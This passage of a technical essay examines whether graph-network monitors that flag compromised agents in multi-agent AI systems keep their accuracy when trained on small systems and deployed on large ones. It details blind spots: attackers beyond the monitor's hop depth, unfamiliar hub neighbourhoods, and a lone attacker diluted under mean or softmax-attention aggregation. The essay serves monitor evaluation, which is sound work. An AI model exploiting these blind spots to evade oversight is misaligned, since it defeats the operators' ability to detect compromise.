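Wang, Luo and Wang prove that no amount of training can make up for a dependency radius that outgrows the monitor's depth. A monitor with $K$ layers sees only $K$ hops, so it is one of the rules $g$ in the formula above, and its mean squared error can't be lower than $\mathcal{E}_N(K)$. If $L_\epsilon(N)$ grows without limit, the error of every monitor of fixed depth eventually exceeds $\epsilon^2$. Fine-tuning on large systems can't lower this bound, because it changes the monitor's weights but not how many hops it sees.

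The failure is easy to miss because the monitor still returns a score for every agent and still catches nearby sources. Evaluators can detect it by breaking accuracy down by distance, since accuracy is high up to the monitor's depth and close to chance beyond it. An operator can also rewrite one agent's text in the recorded messages and see whether another agent's score changes. If the two agents are further apart than the monitor's depth and no global summary links them, the score won't change. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal measure of range and uses it to examine how far common tasks and networks reach.

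The limit matters only if the monitor can't infer distant information from nearby information. In some of Wang, Luo and Wang's tests, the inputs varied smoothly across the graph, and fixed-depth networks learned to infer part of the information beyond their range. An attack that leaves the same wording everywhere would help a shallow monitor in the same way, so a test built on it would overstate how well the monitor handles other attacks.

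A long computation doesn't necessarily mean a large radius. Suppose each agent has a suspicion score that mixes its own evidence $X$ with the average of its neighbours' scores, $Ph_t$:

$$h_{t+1} = \alpha P h_t + (1-\alpha) X, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

The scores start at zero, and each step brings in evidence from one hop further away. Evidence is multiplied by $\alpha$ at each hop, so it weakens with distance. For this damped diffusion on a ring with random inputs of variance 1, Wang, Luo and Wang show that stopping after $k$ steps leaves a mean squared error of at most $\alpha^{2k}$, however many nodes there are and however long the full computation runs. To keep the root-mean-square error below 0.1, four hops are enough if $\alpha$ is 0.5, and 22 are enough if it is 0.9. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, make the same point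 about PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links. The number of steps it needs depends on the damping and the accuracy required, not on the size of the graph.

In an agent system, how far the monitor must see depends on how much of a claim survives each retelling. If agents correct or weaken the claims they pass on, distant sources matter little and a shallow monitor may be enough. If they copy claims faithfully, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the required radius can grow with the system.

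When the radius is bounded, accuracy need not fall much on a larger graph. *GraphUniverse* (Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues, 2025) trained several kinds of network on artificial graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 700. One task was to identify each node's community, which a network can largely do from the features of the node and its neighbours. Most networks' accuracy fell by only about 2% on the larger graphs. This is cleaner evidence about size than the tests on agent systems, because the researchers could add nodes while keeping the other settings the same.

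The second task was to count the triangles (groups of three nodes that all connect to one another) in the whole graph. GIN, a standard message-passing network that adds up the vectors of each node's neighbours, did well on graphs of the training size but failed on larger ones. The more elaborate GPS and NSD networks kept their accuracy, although NSD ran out of memory on the largest graphs.

Distance can't explain GIN's failure, because every triangle lies within one hop of each of its corners. Van Langendonck and colleagues suggest that standard networks overfit to the graph sizes they were trained on. GIN may have learned to estimate triangles from something else, such as the number of connections. In a random graph with a fixed average number of connections per node, total connections grow with the graph while the expected number of triangles stays about the same, so an estimate that works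 at one size fails at another. Even if a bounded radius gives the monitor enough information to get the right answer, training may not have taught it to use that information correctly.

### Running the same layer more times

A monitor can see further if it repeats a layer. If its layers share one set of weights, the operator can repeat the layer 20 times on a large system without new training. Wang, Luo and Wang call this kind of network a looped GNN.

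The difficulty is that a learned layer is never exactly right, and each repeat adds an error. Suppose the correct update shrinks any existing error by a factor $\rho$ below 1, the starting vectors are off by $\delta$, and each use of the learned layer adds an error of at most $\eta$. After $K$ repeats, the total error is at most

$$\rho^K \delta + \frac{1-\rho^K}{1-\rho}\,\eta$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the second term never exceeds 0.1, however long the loop runs. Without shrinking, the errors can add up to 0.79 over 79 repeats. Looping is therefore least safe for the questions that need the most reach, because information that travels far without fading carries its errors with it.

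Wang, Luo and Wang tested looping on damped diffusion tasks, training on graphs of 100 to 200 nodes and testing on up to 20,000. When the network was trained only on final answers, it did best at about its training depth, and further repeats made it worse. When it was also trained on the correct result of each intermediate step, it could use more repeats on larger graphs. The benefit stopped at about 2.5 times the training depth, although the hardest task needed 50 steps at the largest size. If the same ratio held for a two-layer monitor, looping would let it use information from up to five hops away.

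Within that range, the looped network had much lower error than a fixed-depth one. On the task whose radius grew with the diameter, with $\rho = 0.9$ and step-by-step training, the fixed-depth network had a mean squared error of 0.047 at 20,000 nodes, and fine-tuning it on medium-sized graphs reduced this only to 0.038. The looped network reached 0.014 with no fine-tuning, and adapting it to some labelled larger graphs reduced the error further.

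Monitor developers would struggle to copy the step-by-step training, because their labels identify which agents were attackers but don't give the correct vector for each agent after each step. Wang, Luo and Wang had the same problem in chip design, where they could learn from finished layouts but didn't have the intermediate states. They also found that a plain learned layer can become unstable beyond about 1.5 times its training depth, with errors that grow rapidly instead of levelling off. A vendor who proposes to loop a monitor should show its accuracy at each number of repeats, up to the number the large system needs.

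### When small training graphs guarantee the right answer

For at least one problem, training a graph neural network (GNN) on tiny graphs provably gives the right answer on graphs of any size. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a source to every other node. Each node keeps the shortest distance found so far. At every step, it adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the connection between them and keeps the smallest result. A GNN layer that aggregates by taking a minimum has the same form. Researchers call this kind of match algorithmic alignment.

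The guarantee holds only under strict conditions. The network must aggregate by minimum and have at least as many layers as the number of steps, $K$, that it is learning. Its training set must include certain small graphs, mostly simple paths, labelled with the exact result of $K$ steps. The training loss must be the average error plus a penalty for each non-zero weight, and training must bring that loss within $\epsilon$ of its lowest possible value. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, the distance the network computes for every node in every graph is between $1 - M\epsilon$ and $1 + M\epsilon$ times the correct distance, where $M$ is the number of nodes in the training set that the source can reach.

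The proof rules out every other solution. Nerem and colleagues calculate how many non-zero weights the network needs to carry out Bellman-Ford, and they choose training graphs that no network with fewer can fit. The penalty prevents a network close to the lowest loss from having more. With so few weights, each step can only add a scaled distance to a scaled connection length for each neighbour and take the minimum. The path graphs then force the scaling factors close to their correct values, which leaves only Bellman-Ford itself, an algorithm that is correct on any graph. Ordinary training on eight-agent systems offers no such assurance, because many different rules may fit the data and only some of them will work with eighty agents.

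Nerem and colleagues trained a two-layer network with the penalty to compute two steps of the algorithm. Its average relative error was about 0.4% on graphs of 100, 500 and 1,000 nodes, compared with roughly 2% for a network trained without the penalty. When they ran each network three times in a row to compute six steps, the first network's error stayed at or below 0.4%, while the second's rose to between 6% and 10%.

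The theorem doesn't remove the limit on fixed depth. A network that has learned two steps correctly finds the shortest route with at most two connections in a graph of any size, but longer routes take more repeats. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will reach the required loss, as Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*. Nerem and colleagues did reach it, but the result depends on the method. When Wang, Luo and Wang trained their own networks on shortest paths, every version failed, and errors grew between tenfold and a thousandfold from 1,000 to 20,000 nodes.

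Wittig and colleagues extend the guarantee to other problems, including minimum spanning trees (the cheapest set of connections that links every node) and some kinds of dynamic programming. They also show that a standard network can't learn shortest paths unless something marks the source node. In their tests on 64-node graphs, the error score was about 0.003 with the mark and 0.84 to 0.97 without it. An operator who wants to know where a cascade began can't supply that mark, because the source is what the monitor is supposed to find.

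All these results start from a known algorithm. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues go furthest by training a network on an algorithm's individual instructions so that it can repeat them without error on graphs with a limited number of connections per node. Most oversight tasks have no such instructions. Nobody can write down an exact rule for whether a paragraph is malicious, and the cause of a failure is no easier to compute. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines the root cause of a failed run as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Checking this directly would require correcting the error and rerunning the agents, and no known rule gets the same answer by passing scores between neighbours.

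Ordinary code can do some parts of an oversight task without training. If every message has a timestamp and a reliable label for whether it contains a false claim, code can trace the claim back link by link in a system of any size. The learned part then only has to judge single messages, which requires a small, bounded radius. However, one wrong label can break the trail. If the labels are 99% accurate and the mistakes are independent, all the labels along a 79-link trail will be right only about 45% of the time.

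## Comparing agents' neighbourhoods in the small and the large system

The second check is to compare the neighbourhoods of agents in the large system with those in the training data. A monitor can fail on an unfamiliar neighbourhood even when all the information it needs is within range. For example, no eight-agent system contains an agent that receives messages from 79 others, so training on eight-agent systems can't prepare a monitor to score such an agent. An operator can make the comparison using unlabelled recordings of the large system at work.

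### Neighbourhood patterns

Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, give an exact definition of what a GNN can distinguish about a node. Suppose each agent's text falls into one of a few categories, such as clean or suspect. At depth 0, the pattern of agent $v$ is just its own category, $c_v$. At each further depth, the pattern is the agent's previous pattern together with a count of the previous patterns among the agents that write to it:

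$$p_0(v) = c_v, \qquad p_d(v) = \big(p_{d-1}(v),\ \{\{p_{d-1}(u) : u \text{ sends to } v\}\}\big)$$

The double braces mean that repeats count, so two suspect senders are different from one.

Suppose that in the system of a planner, a searcher, a checker and a writer, only the searcher's text is suspect. At depth 1, the writer's pattern is "clean, hears from one suspect and one clean agent". The planner and the checker share the pattern "clean, hears from one clean agent". They differ only at depth 2, because the planner hears from the writer, which hears from a suspect agent, while the checker hears from the planner, which hears only from the clean writer.

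A GNN with $d$ layers gives the same output to any two nodes with the same pattern at depth $d$, so a one-layer monitor must give the planner and the checker the same score, whatever its weights. Yehudai and colleagues also prove a converse: for any finite list of patterns and any choice of output for each, some GNN with $d+2$ layers produces exactly those outputs, so the output for one pattern does not constrain the output for another.

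### Perfect on small systems, wrong on large ones

This freedom makes unseen patterns dangerous. Suppose a GNN of depth $d$ can solve some task on graphs of every size, and every large graph contains at least one node whose pattern never occurs in the small graphs. Yehudai and colleagues prove that another GNN, at most three layers deeper, gives perfect answers on the small graphs and arbitrarily bad ones on every large graph.

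The proof constructs the bad network. Its first $d$ layers count neighbours of each kind, which gives every pattern its own code. The next layers are a lookup table from codes to outputs. The table holds the right outputs for patterns in the small graphs, along with an extra number that is 0 for those patterns and 1 for unseen ones. The readout adds up these extra numbers over all nodes, so the total is 0 on any small graph and at least 1 on any large one. The last layer multiplies the total by a large constant and adds the result to the answer.

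For scores on single nodes, the result is more gradual. Let $P_1(A)$ and $P_2(A)$ be the shares of nodes in the small and large graphs whose patterns belong to a set $A$. For any $\epsilon > 0$, some network has an error rate below $\epsilon$ on the small graphs and an error rate on the large graphs of

$$\Delta(\epsilon) = \max_{A:\,P_1(A) < \epsilon} P_2(A)$$

This network is wrong only on patterns that are rare or absent in the small graphs, so its error on larger graphs depends on how common those patterns are there.

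The proofs show that such networks exist, but not that training will produce one. Nerem and colleagues proved a guarantee for shortest paths which shows that well-chosen training can rule them out. *Learning on Random Balls is Sufficient for Estimating (Some) Graph Parameters* (2021) makes the same distinction for networks that work at every size, pointing out that one may exist without training ever finding it.

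Yehudai and colleagues show that ordinary training goes wrong in one simple case, where a one-layer linear network is trained to count the links in a graph. If every node starts with the value 1, the network's output for a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ links is $n(w_1 + b) + 2m w_2$, where $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are the learned weights. This is right for all graphs only if $w_1 + b = 0$ and $w_2 = 1/2$. But if every training graph is a ring, which has as many links as nodes, then $w_1 + b = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$ also fits perfectly. With those weights, the network counts nodes, so for eighty fully connected agents it would output 80, when the right answer is 3,160.

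Infinitely many other weights fit the rings. Training in small steps ends at the solution nearest to its random starting point, and the probability that this is the correct one is zero. Adding rings of different sizes wouldn't help, because every ring has the same ratio of links to nodes. Adding graphs with a different ratio would leave only the correct solution.

### Experiments on random graphs

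To see what larger networks learn, Yehudai and colleagues labelled random graphs with the output of a "teacher" GNN with random weights, then trained a "student" GNN to reproduce the labels. The student had as many layers as the teacher and was wider, so it could represent a solution that was perfect on graphs of every size. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, and each pair of nodes was linked with probability 0.3. On new graphs of that size, the student's error was practically zero.

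When the researchers kept the link probability at 0.3, the error grew as the test graphs grew to 150 nodes, and they saw the same trend up to 500 nodes in a further test. The error grew far less when they lowered the probability to keep the average number of neighbours constant. They also fixed the test size at 100 nodes and varied the link probability from 0.05 to 0.5. The error was lowest at 0.15, where nodes had about as many neighbours as in training.

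The effect appeared even when the task was to report how many neighbours a node has. On 100-node graphs, a three-layer network's scaled error was 348 when the link probability was 0.3 and 0.0012 when it was 0.15. The ten training runs behind the 348 differed widely, so its exact value means little, but the difference between the two errors is too large to be due to chance.

Deeper networks had larger errors. In a test on finding the size of the largest fully linked group, going from one layer to three raised the error from 402 to 2,325 when larger graphs were denser, but only from 96 to 119 when the graphs were adjusted to keep the number of neighbours about the same. Each extra layer divides nodes into more patterns, so a large graph is more likely to contain new ones.

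Later experiments fit this account. *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks* (2026) trained neural networks to split a graph's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. With the link probability fixed at 0.1, the better network fell short of the best solution by 0.6% on graphs of 100 nodes, the training size, and by 4.1% on graphs of 200. The experiment didn't include graphs whose number of neighbours per node stayed constant as size increased, so it can't separate the effect of more nodes from that of more neighbours per node.

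*When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (Laber, Eliassi-Rad and Klein, 2026) tests neural networks that were trained to predict how activity spreads through graphs of 64 nodes on graphs of up to 8,192 nodes, with the other graph settings kept the same. The error rose little in graphs where nodes had similar numbers of neighbours, but for most kinds of activity it rose noticeably in graphs with hubs, which are nodes with far more neighbours than average. In three of the five kinds, a node's activity grows with its number of neighbours, so hubs in large graphs reach values that never occurred in training. In a model of infection, activity doesn't grow in this way, and the error stayed low even with hubs. An unfamiliar neighbourhood therefore raises the error most when it also pushes the neural network's values outside the range seen in training.

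### Accuracy losses on real graphs

The evidence from real data is weaker. Yehudai and colleagues trained on the smaller half of the graphs in each of seven datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks, and tested on the largest tenth. Average accuracy was 70.0% on small graphs and 63.5% on large ones. They also measured the distance between the patterns in the two groups, where 0 means identical proportions and 1 means no overlap. The last column gives the share of graphs in the first of each dataset's two classes.

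| Dataset | Pattern distance | Accuracy, small graphs | Accuracy, large graphs | First class, small → large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D&D (proteins) | 0.15 | 71.1% | 76.3% | 35% → 80% |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 0.16 | 75.5% | 65.9% | 62% → 19% |
| NCI109 (molecules) | 0.16 | 78.4% | 68.9% | 62% → 21% |
| Proteins | 0.48 | 75.4% | 76.0% | 42% → 90% |
| IMDB (film actors) | 0.99 | 63.2% | 55.9% | 49% → 56% |
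| Deezer (music listeners) | 1.00 | 56.5% | 41.1% | 45% → 65% |
| Twitch (streaming users) | 1.00 | 69.7% | 60.5% | 39% → 58% |

Datasets with larger distances did not consistently lose more accuracy. NCI1 lost about ten points at a distance of 0.16, while Proteins lost none at 0.48. Across the seven datasets, the correlation between distance and lost accuracy is about 0.47, which could easily be chance with so few cases. The distance is also a rough measure because it covers only the twenty most common depth-2 patterns in each group.

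The last column suggests another problem. In Proteins, the first class makes up 42% of the small graphs and 90% of the large ones, so a program that always answered "first class" would beat the trained network on large graphs by 14 percentage points. Accuracy may therefore appear stable from small to large graphs only because the mix of classes has changed. The same could happen with a monitor if the share of compromised agents differs between the small and large tests.

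Li, Koutra and Yan (2023), in *Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data*, removed this problem by giving the small and large test sets the same class proportions. GIN, which adds up neighbours' vectors, then did much worse on the large test sets. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 74.6 to 50.2 on Proteins, from 62.2 to 44.3 on NCI1 and from 62.4 to 33.2 on NCI109. The apparent success on Proteins was therefore probably an artefact, but the losses still don't follow the pattern distances.

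Li and colleagues argue that biological graphs of different sizes differ much more in the length of their cycles, the closed loops of nodes, than in their neighbour counts. The distributions of neighbour counts were only 10% to 15% further apart between graphs of different sizes than between graphs of similar size. Neighbourhood patterns don't show cycle length. In both a ring of eight identical nodes and a ring of eighty, every node has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, and so on at any depth.

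This is a gap in the check, because when the patterns are familiar, the monitor will treat an agent as it treated similar agents in training, even if the right answer has changed. For example, agents in a loop may pass a claim around until it returns to its author looking like independent confirmation. If the danger depends on the loop's length, the monitor can't account for that unless the texts reveal the length. It is not known how far the finding about cycles extends beyond biology, and *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) lists as an open question which structural statistics control transfer between sizes.

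### From eight agents to eighty

The comparison of agent systems can start with the wiring alone. The table treats all texts as identical and assumes that the monitor was trained on eight-agent systems with the same kind of wiring. In the random wiring, each possible link exists with probability 0.2.

| Wiring | Neighbours, 8 agents | Neighbours, 80 agents | New to a one-layer monitor | New to a two-layer monitor |
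|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | None | None |
| Star | Hub 7, others 1 | Hub 79, others 1 | The hub | All 80 agents |
| Every agent writes to every other | 7 | 79 | All 80 agents | All 80 agents |
| Random | 1.4 on average | 15.8 on average | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The chain is the safest case. Interior agents have two neighbours however long the chain is, and for a two-layer monitor, chains of eight contain every pattern found in a chain of eighty. This isn't true of deeper monitors. With four layers, every agent in the chain of eight has a pattern that reveals at least one end of the chain. In the chain of eighty, 72 agents are too far from either end for that, so 90% of the agents have a pattern that was absent from training. Adding layers to extend a monitor's range can therefore introduce patterns it wasn't trained on.

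In a star, only the hub's number of neighbours changes, but the hub matters most because every message between the other agents passes through it. Average accuracy would hide a failure on the hub, since a monitor that always scored the hub wrongly and every other agent correctly would still be 98.75% accurate on eighty agents. With two layers, the change also affects the outer agents, because each receives information from a hub with 79 neighbours instead of 7. An evaluator should therefore report errors on hubs separately and plot the error rate against the number of neighbours.

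If agents are linked at random with probability 0.2, almost all neighbourhoods in the large system are unfamiliar to the monitor. An agent among eight can have at most seven neighbours, and only about 0.6% of agents among eighty have seven or fewer. Under the formula for $\Delta(\epsilon)$, a monitor could make no mistakes on eight agents and still be wrong about more than 99% of the agents in the large system. Keeping the average at 1.4 neighbours, as in the small system, would require lowering the link probability to about 0.018. How an operator connects the added agents therefore matters more than how many there are. Most neighbourhoods stay familiar if the operator adds separate small teams, but they all change if every agent joins one shared channel.

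In a fully connected system, each agent has more neighbours as the system grows, so if a monitor counts neighbours, every agent in a larger system differs from those it was trained on. Wittig and colleagues prove that if a network can output a node's number of neighbours, no finite training set can come close to every fully connected graph. A monitor that adds up messages without limit therefore has this problem whatever finite set of systems it is trained on.

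Whether the large system's agents are effectively new to the monitor depends on how it combines messages. Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, point out that a small graph and a large one can count as the same object under one rule and as different objects under another. A network that averages messages may treat a graph and a version with every node copied ten times as equivalent, but a network that sums them doesn't. Suppose a fully connected system of eight agents has one attacker, and a fully connected system of eighty has ten. An honest agent hears from 1 attacker among 7 senders (14.3%) in the small system and 10 among 79 (12.7%) in the large one. The average of its incoming messages therefore hardly changes, while their sum grows about elevenfold.

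### Measuring overlap when agents exchange text

Yehudai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of patterns assumes a finite set of categories and assumes that links carry no data. Text embeddings vary continuously, and two different texts almost never have the same embedding. If patterns had to match exactly, almost every agent would have a new one, even in a second run of the same eight-agent system.

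Sorting the texts into twenty categories still leaves about 13 million possible depth-1 patterns for an agent with seven neighbours, so most would never occur twice. It is more useful to measure how close an agent's surroundings are to those in the training data.

Chuang and Jegelka (2022), in *Tree Mover's Distance*, provide a way to do this. For each node, they draw a tree with the node at the root, its neighbours below it, their neighbours below them, and so on. The distance between two trees is

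$$D_k(u,v) = \lVert x_u - x_v \rVert + w \cdot \text{match}\big(D_{k-1};\ N(u), N(v)\big)$$

Here $x_u$ and $x_v$ are the nodes' embeddings, $N(u)$ and $N(v)$ are their neighbours, and $w$ is a weight. The second term is the smallest total distance that can be achieved by pairing the neighbours of $u$ with those of $v$. If one node has more neighbours, each extra one is paired with a blank whose embedding is all zeros. At the last level, the distance depends only on the embeddings.

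An operator could adapt this to a monitor as follows:

1. Record some runs of the large system and collect the monitor's training runs. Encode the texts exactly as the monitor does.
2. Build a tree for each agent, following messages back to their senders for as many hops as the monitor has layers. If the monitor also reads embeddings on the edges, attach them to the senders.
3. For each agent in the large system, find the distance to the nearest agent in the training data.
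4. Do the same for agents in some eight-agent runs left out of the training data, and note the distance that 95% of them fall within.
5. Report the share of agents in the large system that fall within this distance. This is the overlap. List hubs and other critical agents separately.

The distance has to match how the monitor combines information from neighbours. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and $w$ is 0.5, the weight Chuang and Jegelka used in their classification tests. A hub with 79 neighbours and one with 7 are then at least 36 apart, because 72 neighbours are paired with blanks and each adds at least 0.5. The hubs' own texts add at most 2. Such a large distance is reasonable if the monitor sums over neighbours. If it averages, the operator should match proportions of neighbours instead, so that having more neighbours does not itself add distance. To find out whether the novelty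 comes from what agents write or from how they are connected, the operator can repeat the measurement with the embeddings alone and then with all texts set equal.

There is some evidence that this kind of distance predicts lost accuracy. Chuang and Jegelka sorted the Proteins dataset into eight groups by graph size, trained on the smallest graphs and tested on the rest. The correlation between distance and lost accuracy was 0.83, but this comes from a handful of groups in one dataset. They also sorted by size alone, so the class proportions probably changed from group to group too. Nobody seems to have tested the distance on a monitor of AI agents.

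The calculation should be fast enough to be practical. Comparing two whole graphs of about 30 nodes took 0.34 seconds on average, and comparing two of about 284 nodes took 32 seconds. Densely connected systems take longer, but an operator can save time by comparing only a sample of the training runs.

Recordings of normal work mainly show whether honest agents will look unfamiliar, which affects how many false alarms there are. To learn about missed attacks, the operator also has to plant attacks in the large system and measure the overlap for the attackers and the agents they influence.

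### Acting on a high or low overlap

With a high overlap, an operator has a reason to expect similar behaviour at the larger size. Wittig and colleagues turn this into a guarantee under strict conditions. Let $r$ be the distance from an agent to its nearest training case and $e$ the monitor's error on that case. Let $L_f$ and $L_*$ be the most that the monitor's score and the right answer can change per unit of distance. The error on the new agent is then at most

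$$e + (L_f + L_*)\,r$$

If the training data contains a case near every agent that could occur, and training keeps both $e$ and $L_f$ small, the monitor is accurate on systems of any size. Wittig and colleagues don't show that ordinary training will achieve this.

The bound is usually too loose to certify a monitor. Chuang and Jegelka bound $L_f$ for a standard network by multiplying the largest factors by which each stage can stretch a difference. If two layers and a scoring step can each double a difference, $L_f$ could be 8, and a distance of 0.1 would allow an error of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The right answer may not change smoothly either. "Delete the backup" and "don't delete the backup" can have similar embeddings, although only the first is dangerous.

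Even when the small and large systems contain the same kinds of neighbourhood, a monitor's average accuracy can change because the proportions differ. Suppose a two-layer monitor is 99% accurate on the end agents of a chain, 95% on the agents next to them and 85% on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 91% on a chain of eight, where half the agents are at or next to an end. On a chain of eighty it is 86%, although its accuracy on each kind of agent is the same. An operator can predict this drop by measuring accuracy for each kind of neighbourhood in the small systems and weighting the results by how common each kind is in the large one.

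A monitor may still work on the large system when the overlap is low. In Wittig and colleagues' shortest-path tests, a network that takes minimums had about as low an error on graphs of 256 nodes as on graphs of 64, even when the number of neighbours was unlimited. It had learned a rule that holds for any number of neighbours. A monitor might also have learned such a rule, but its accuracy on eight agents can't show whether it has.

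For agents outside the overlap, the operator therefore needs labelled cases from the large system itself. If only the hub is unfamiliar, a modest set of runs, some with the hub compromised and some with it honest, would test the monitor where it is most likely to fail. If nearly every agent is unfamiliar, the small-system results cannot justify approving the monitor. The developer then has to test it across the whole large system or adapt it, for example by training it further on unlabelled large graphs, as Yehudai and colleagues propose.

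## Choosing how the monitor combines messages as agents are added

The third check is whether the monitor still combines messages correctly when agents receive them from many more senders. Each layer combines the messages into one vector, and later steps apply weights that the monitor learned on small systems. If the vector changes just because there are more senders, those weights will no longer process it correctly, even when every message is of a familiar kind and comes from one hop away.

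### One compromised sender among 7, then among 79

Suppose again that each message is a single number measuring how strongly a text pushes a false claim. Honest agents send 0.1 and compromised agents send 0.9. If all agents write to one another, each receives messages from 7 others in a system of eight and from 79 in a system of eighty. The table shows the combined value under each aggregation rule. For attention, a compromised sender's score is 3 points higher than an honest sender's.

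| Rule | 7 honest | 1 of 7 compromised | 79 honest | 1 of 79 compromised | 11 of 79 compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Sum | 0.7 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 8.7 | 16.7 |
| Maximum | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Attention | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.71 |

With a mean, the compromised sender's weight falls from 1/7 to 1/79. A monitor that learned to flag any mean above 0.16 would catch this sender in the small system and miss it in the large one. With a sum, the compromised sender still adds 0.8 more than an honest one would, but the number of honest terms rises from 6 to 78. A monitor that learned to flag any sum above 1.1 would flag every agent in the large system, whether or not any agent was compromised.

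Although the mean and the sum fail in opposite directions, they contain the same evidence. Suppose honest messages vary around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The extra 0.8 is then 3.0 times the random variation in a sum of 7 messages, but only 0.9 times the variation in a sum of 79. The ratios are the same for the mean because it is the sum divided by the number of senders. Giving the network the number of senders would correct the false alarms, but it wouldn't make the compromised sender as easy to detect among 79 as it was among 7.

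A maximum keeps the signal at 0.9, but it also picks up the highest-scoring honest message. If 1% of honest messages score as high as a compromised one, perhaps because the agent is quoting the false claim to refute it, the chance of at least one such message is 7% among 7 honest senders and 55% among 79. Levin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fed untrained networks increasingly large sets of random numbers from a bell curve. The outputs stabilized when the network used the mean but kept growing when it used the maximum.

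In the last column of the table, the attacker share stays at about 14%. The mean returns to 0.21 and is more reliable than in the small system, because the increase is now about ten times the random variation. The right rule therefore depends on what stays constant as the system grows. If one searcher reads a poisoned web page, there is one compromised agent no matter how many others the operator adds, and a maximum is the better choice. If a seventh of all agents use a hijacked tool, the number of compromised agents grows with the system, and a mean works well. If the operator adds agents but each still receives messages from only seven others, all four rules behave as they did before.

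Levin and colleagues' experiments on sets of points also show that the best rule depends on the question. In one task, networks had to estimate a statistical property of the distribution that the points came from. After training on sets of 500 points, the network using the mean did best on sets of up to 4,500, while the outputs of the network using a sum became far too large. In another task, networks had to find the greatest distance of any point from the origin. After training on sets of 20 points, the network using the maximum did best on sets of up to 200.

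Averaging can lower accuracy even when the size doesn't change. *When Design Rules Break* (2026) compared versions of GIN with different aggregation rules. On one group of graphs, average accuracy was 0.80 with a sum, 0.78 with a maximum and 0.53 with a mean. On a graph of products that Amazon customers bought together, the sum reached 0.83 and the other two 0.37, possibly because the number of neighbours was informative. The average of ten identical suspicious messages is the same as one such message, so a monitor that averages can't distinguish the two cases unless it also receives the count.

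### How attention weakens

Attention looks like a way around this, since the network can learn to give suspicious messages more weight. But it usually computes the weights with a softmax, which makes the senders compete. If one sender's score is $\Delta$ higher than those of the other $n-1$, its weight is

$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}$$

With an advantage of 3, this weight is 0.77 for 7 senders and 0.20 for 79. Keeping it at 0.77 for 79 senders would require an advantage of about 5.6. The required advantage grows with the logarithm of the number of senders, as *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows for the general case of several high-scoring items.

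Training cannot stop softmax attention from spreading out as the number of items, $n$, grows if the scores stay within a fixed range. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that when this range has width $\delta$, no item's weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$ at the standard temperature of 1. They also trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention focused on the right item at those sizes, but the weights became closer to equal as the sets grew.

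At eighty agents, the problem may still be mild. Veličković and colleagues measured the range of attention scores in two of Google's Gemma language models as they read about 4,000 tokens of code. The average range was 5.7 in one model and 5.8 in the other. If a monitor scored a compromised sender 5.7 higher than each of the other 78 senders, the compromised sender would still get a weight of 0.79. Developers should therefore report how much higher their monitor scores compromised senders, because knowing that a monitor uses attention does little to predict how it will behave.

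One fix is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested this on the card game SET, where an attention layer had to find two cards on the table that complete a set with a card in hand. With weights set by hand and sharpness tuned for 8 cards, the layer made errors once there were 48. With the growing factor, it made no errors in tests up to 364 cards. Keeping only the highest-scoring pairs, which amounts to taking a maximum, worked at every size.

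Another repair is to replace the softmax with a rule that can give a weight of exactly zero, such as α-entmax in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*. With α-entmax, the score advantage a sender needs to take all the weight doesn't depend on the number of other senders. If α is 1.5 and the other senders have equal scores, an advantage of 2 is enough.

Sharper attention helps only if the right sender has the highest score. Mohsenvand trained networks to pick the highest-priority item from sets of up to 16, and their learned scores were off by a few thousandths of the priority range. These errors didn't affect the answer among 16 items but changed it among thousands. Veličković and colleagues warn that switching a trained Transformer to a pure maximum can reduce its accuracy because of such errors. In Mohsenvand's card game, however, the same switch raised the accuracy of trained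 layers at 364 cards from 72.0% to 99.8%. A developer who sharpens a monitor's attention after training therefore has to test whether accuracy has improved.

### Readouts and comparisons with the whole system

The same choice arises when a readout turns agents' scores into one verdict. Suppose a compromised agent scores 0.9 and honest ones score 0.1. The mean score with one compromised agent is 0.20 in a system of eight and 0.11 in a system of eighty, while a healthy system of any size has a mean of 0.10. The sum is 1.6 for eight agents with one compromised, but 8.0 for eighty healthy agents. The mean indicates what share of the agents are compromised, the sum indicates how many are (after subtracting what honest agents would contribute), and the maximum indicates whether any are. The alarm threshold for a maximum must account for the number of agents.

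G-Safeguard doesn't require this choice because it scores agents one by one and has no readout for the whole system. BlindGuard also gives no output for the whole system, but it does compare each agent with the whole system.

That comparison gets easier when similar honest agents join and the number of attackers stays the same, as in the fifty-agent test by Miao and colleagues. The advantage can disappear if the honest agents differ from one another, which is more likely in a large system with many kinds of work.

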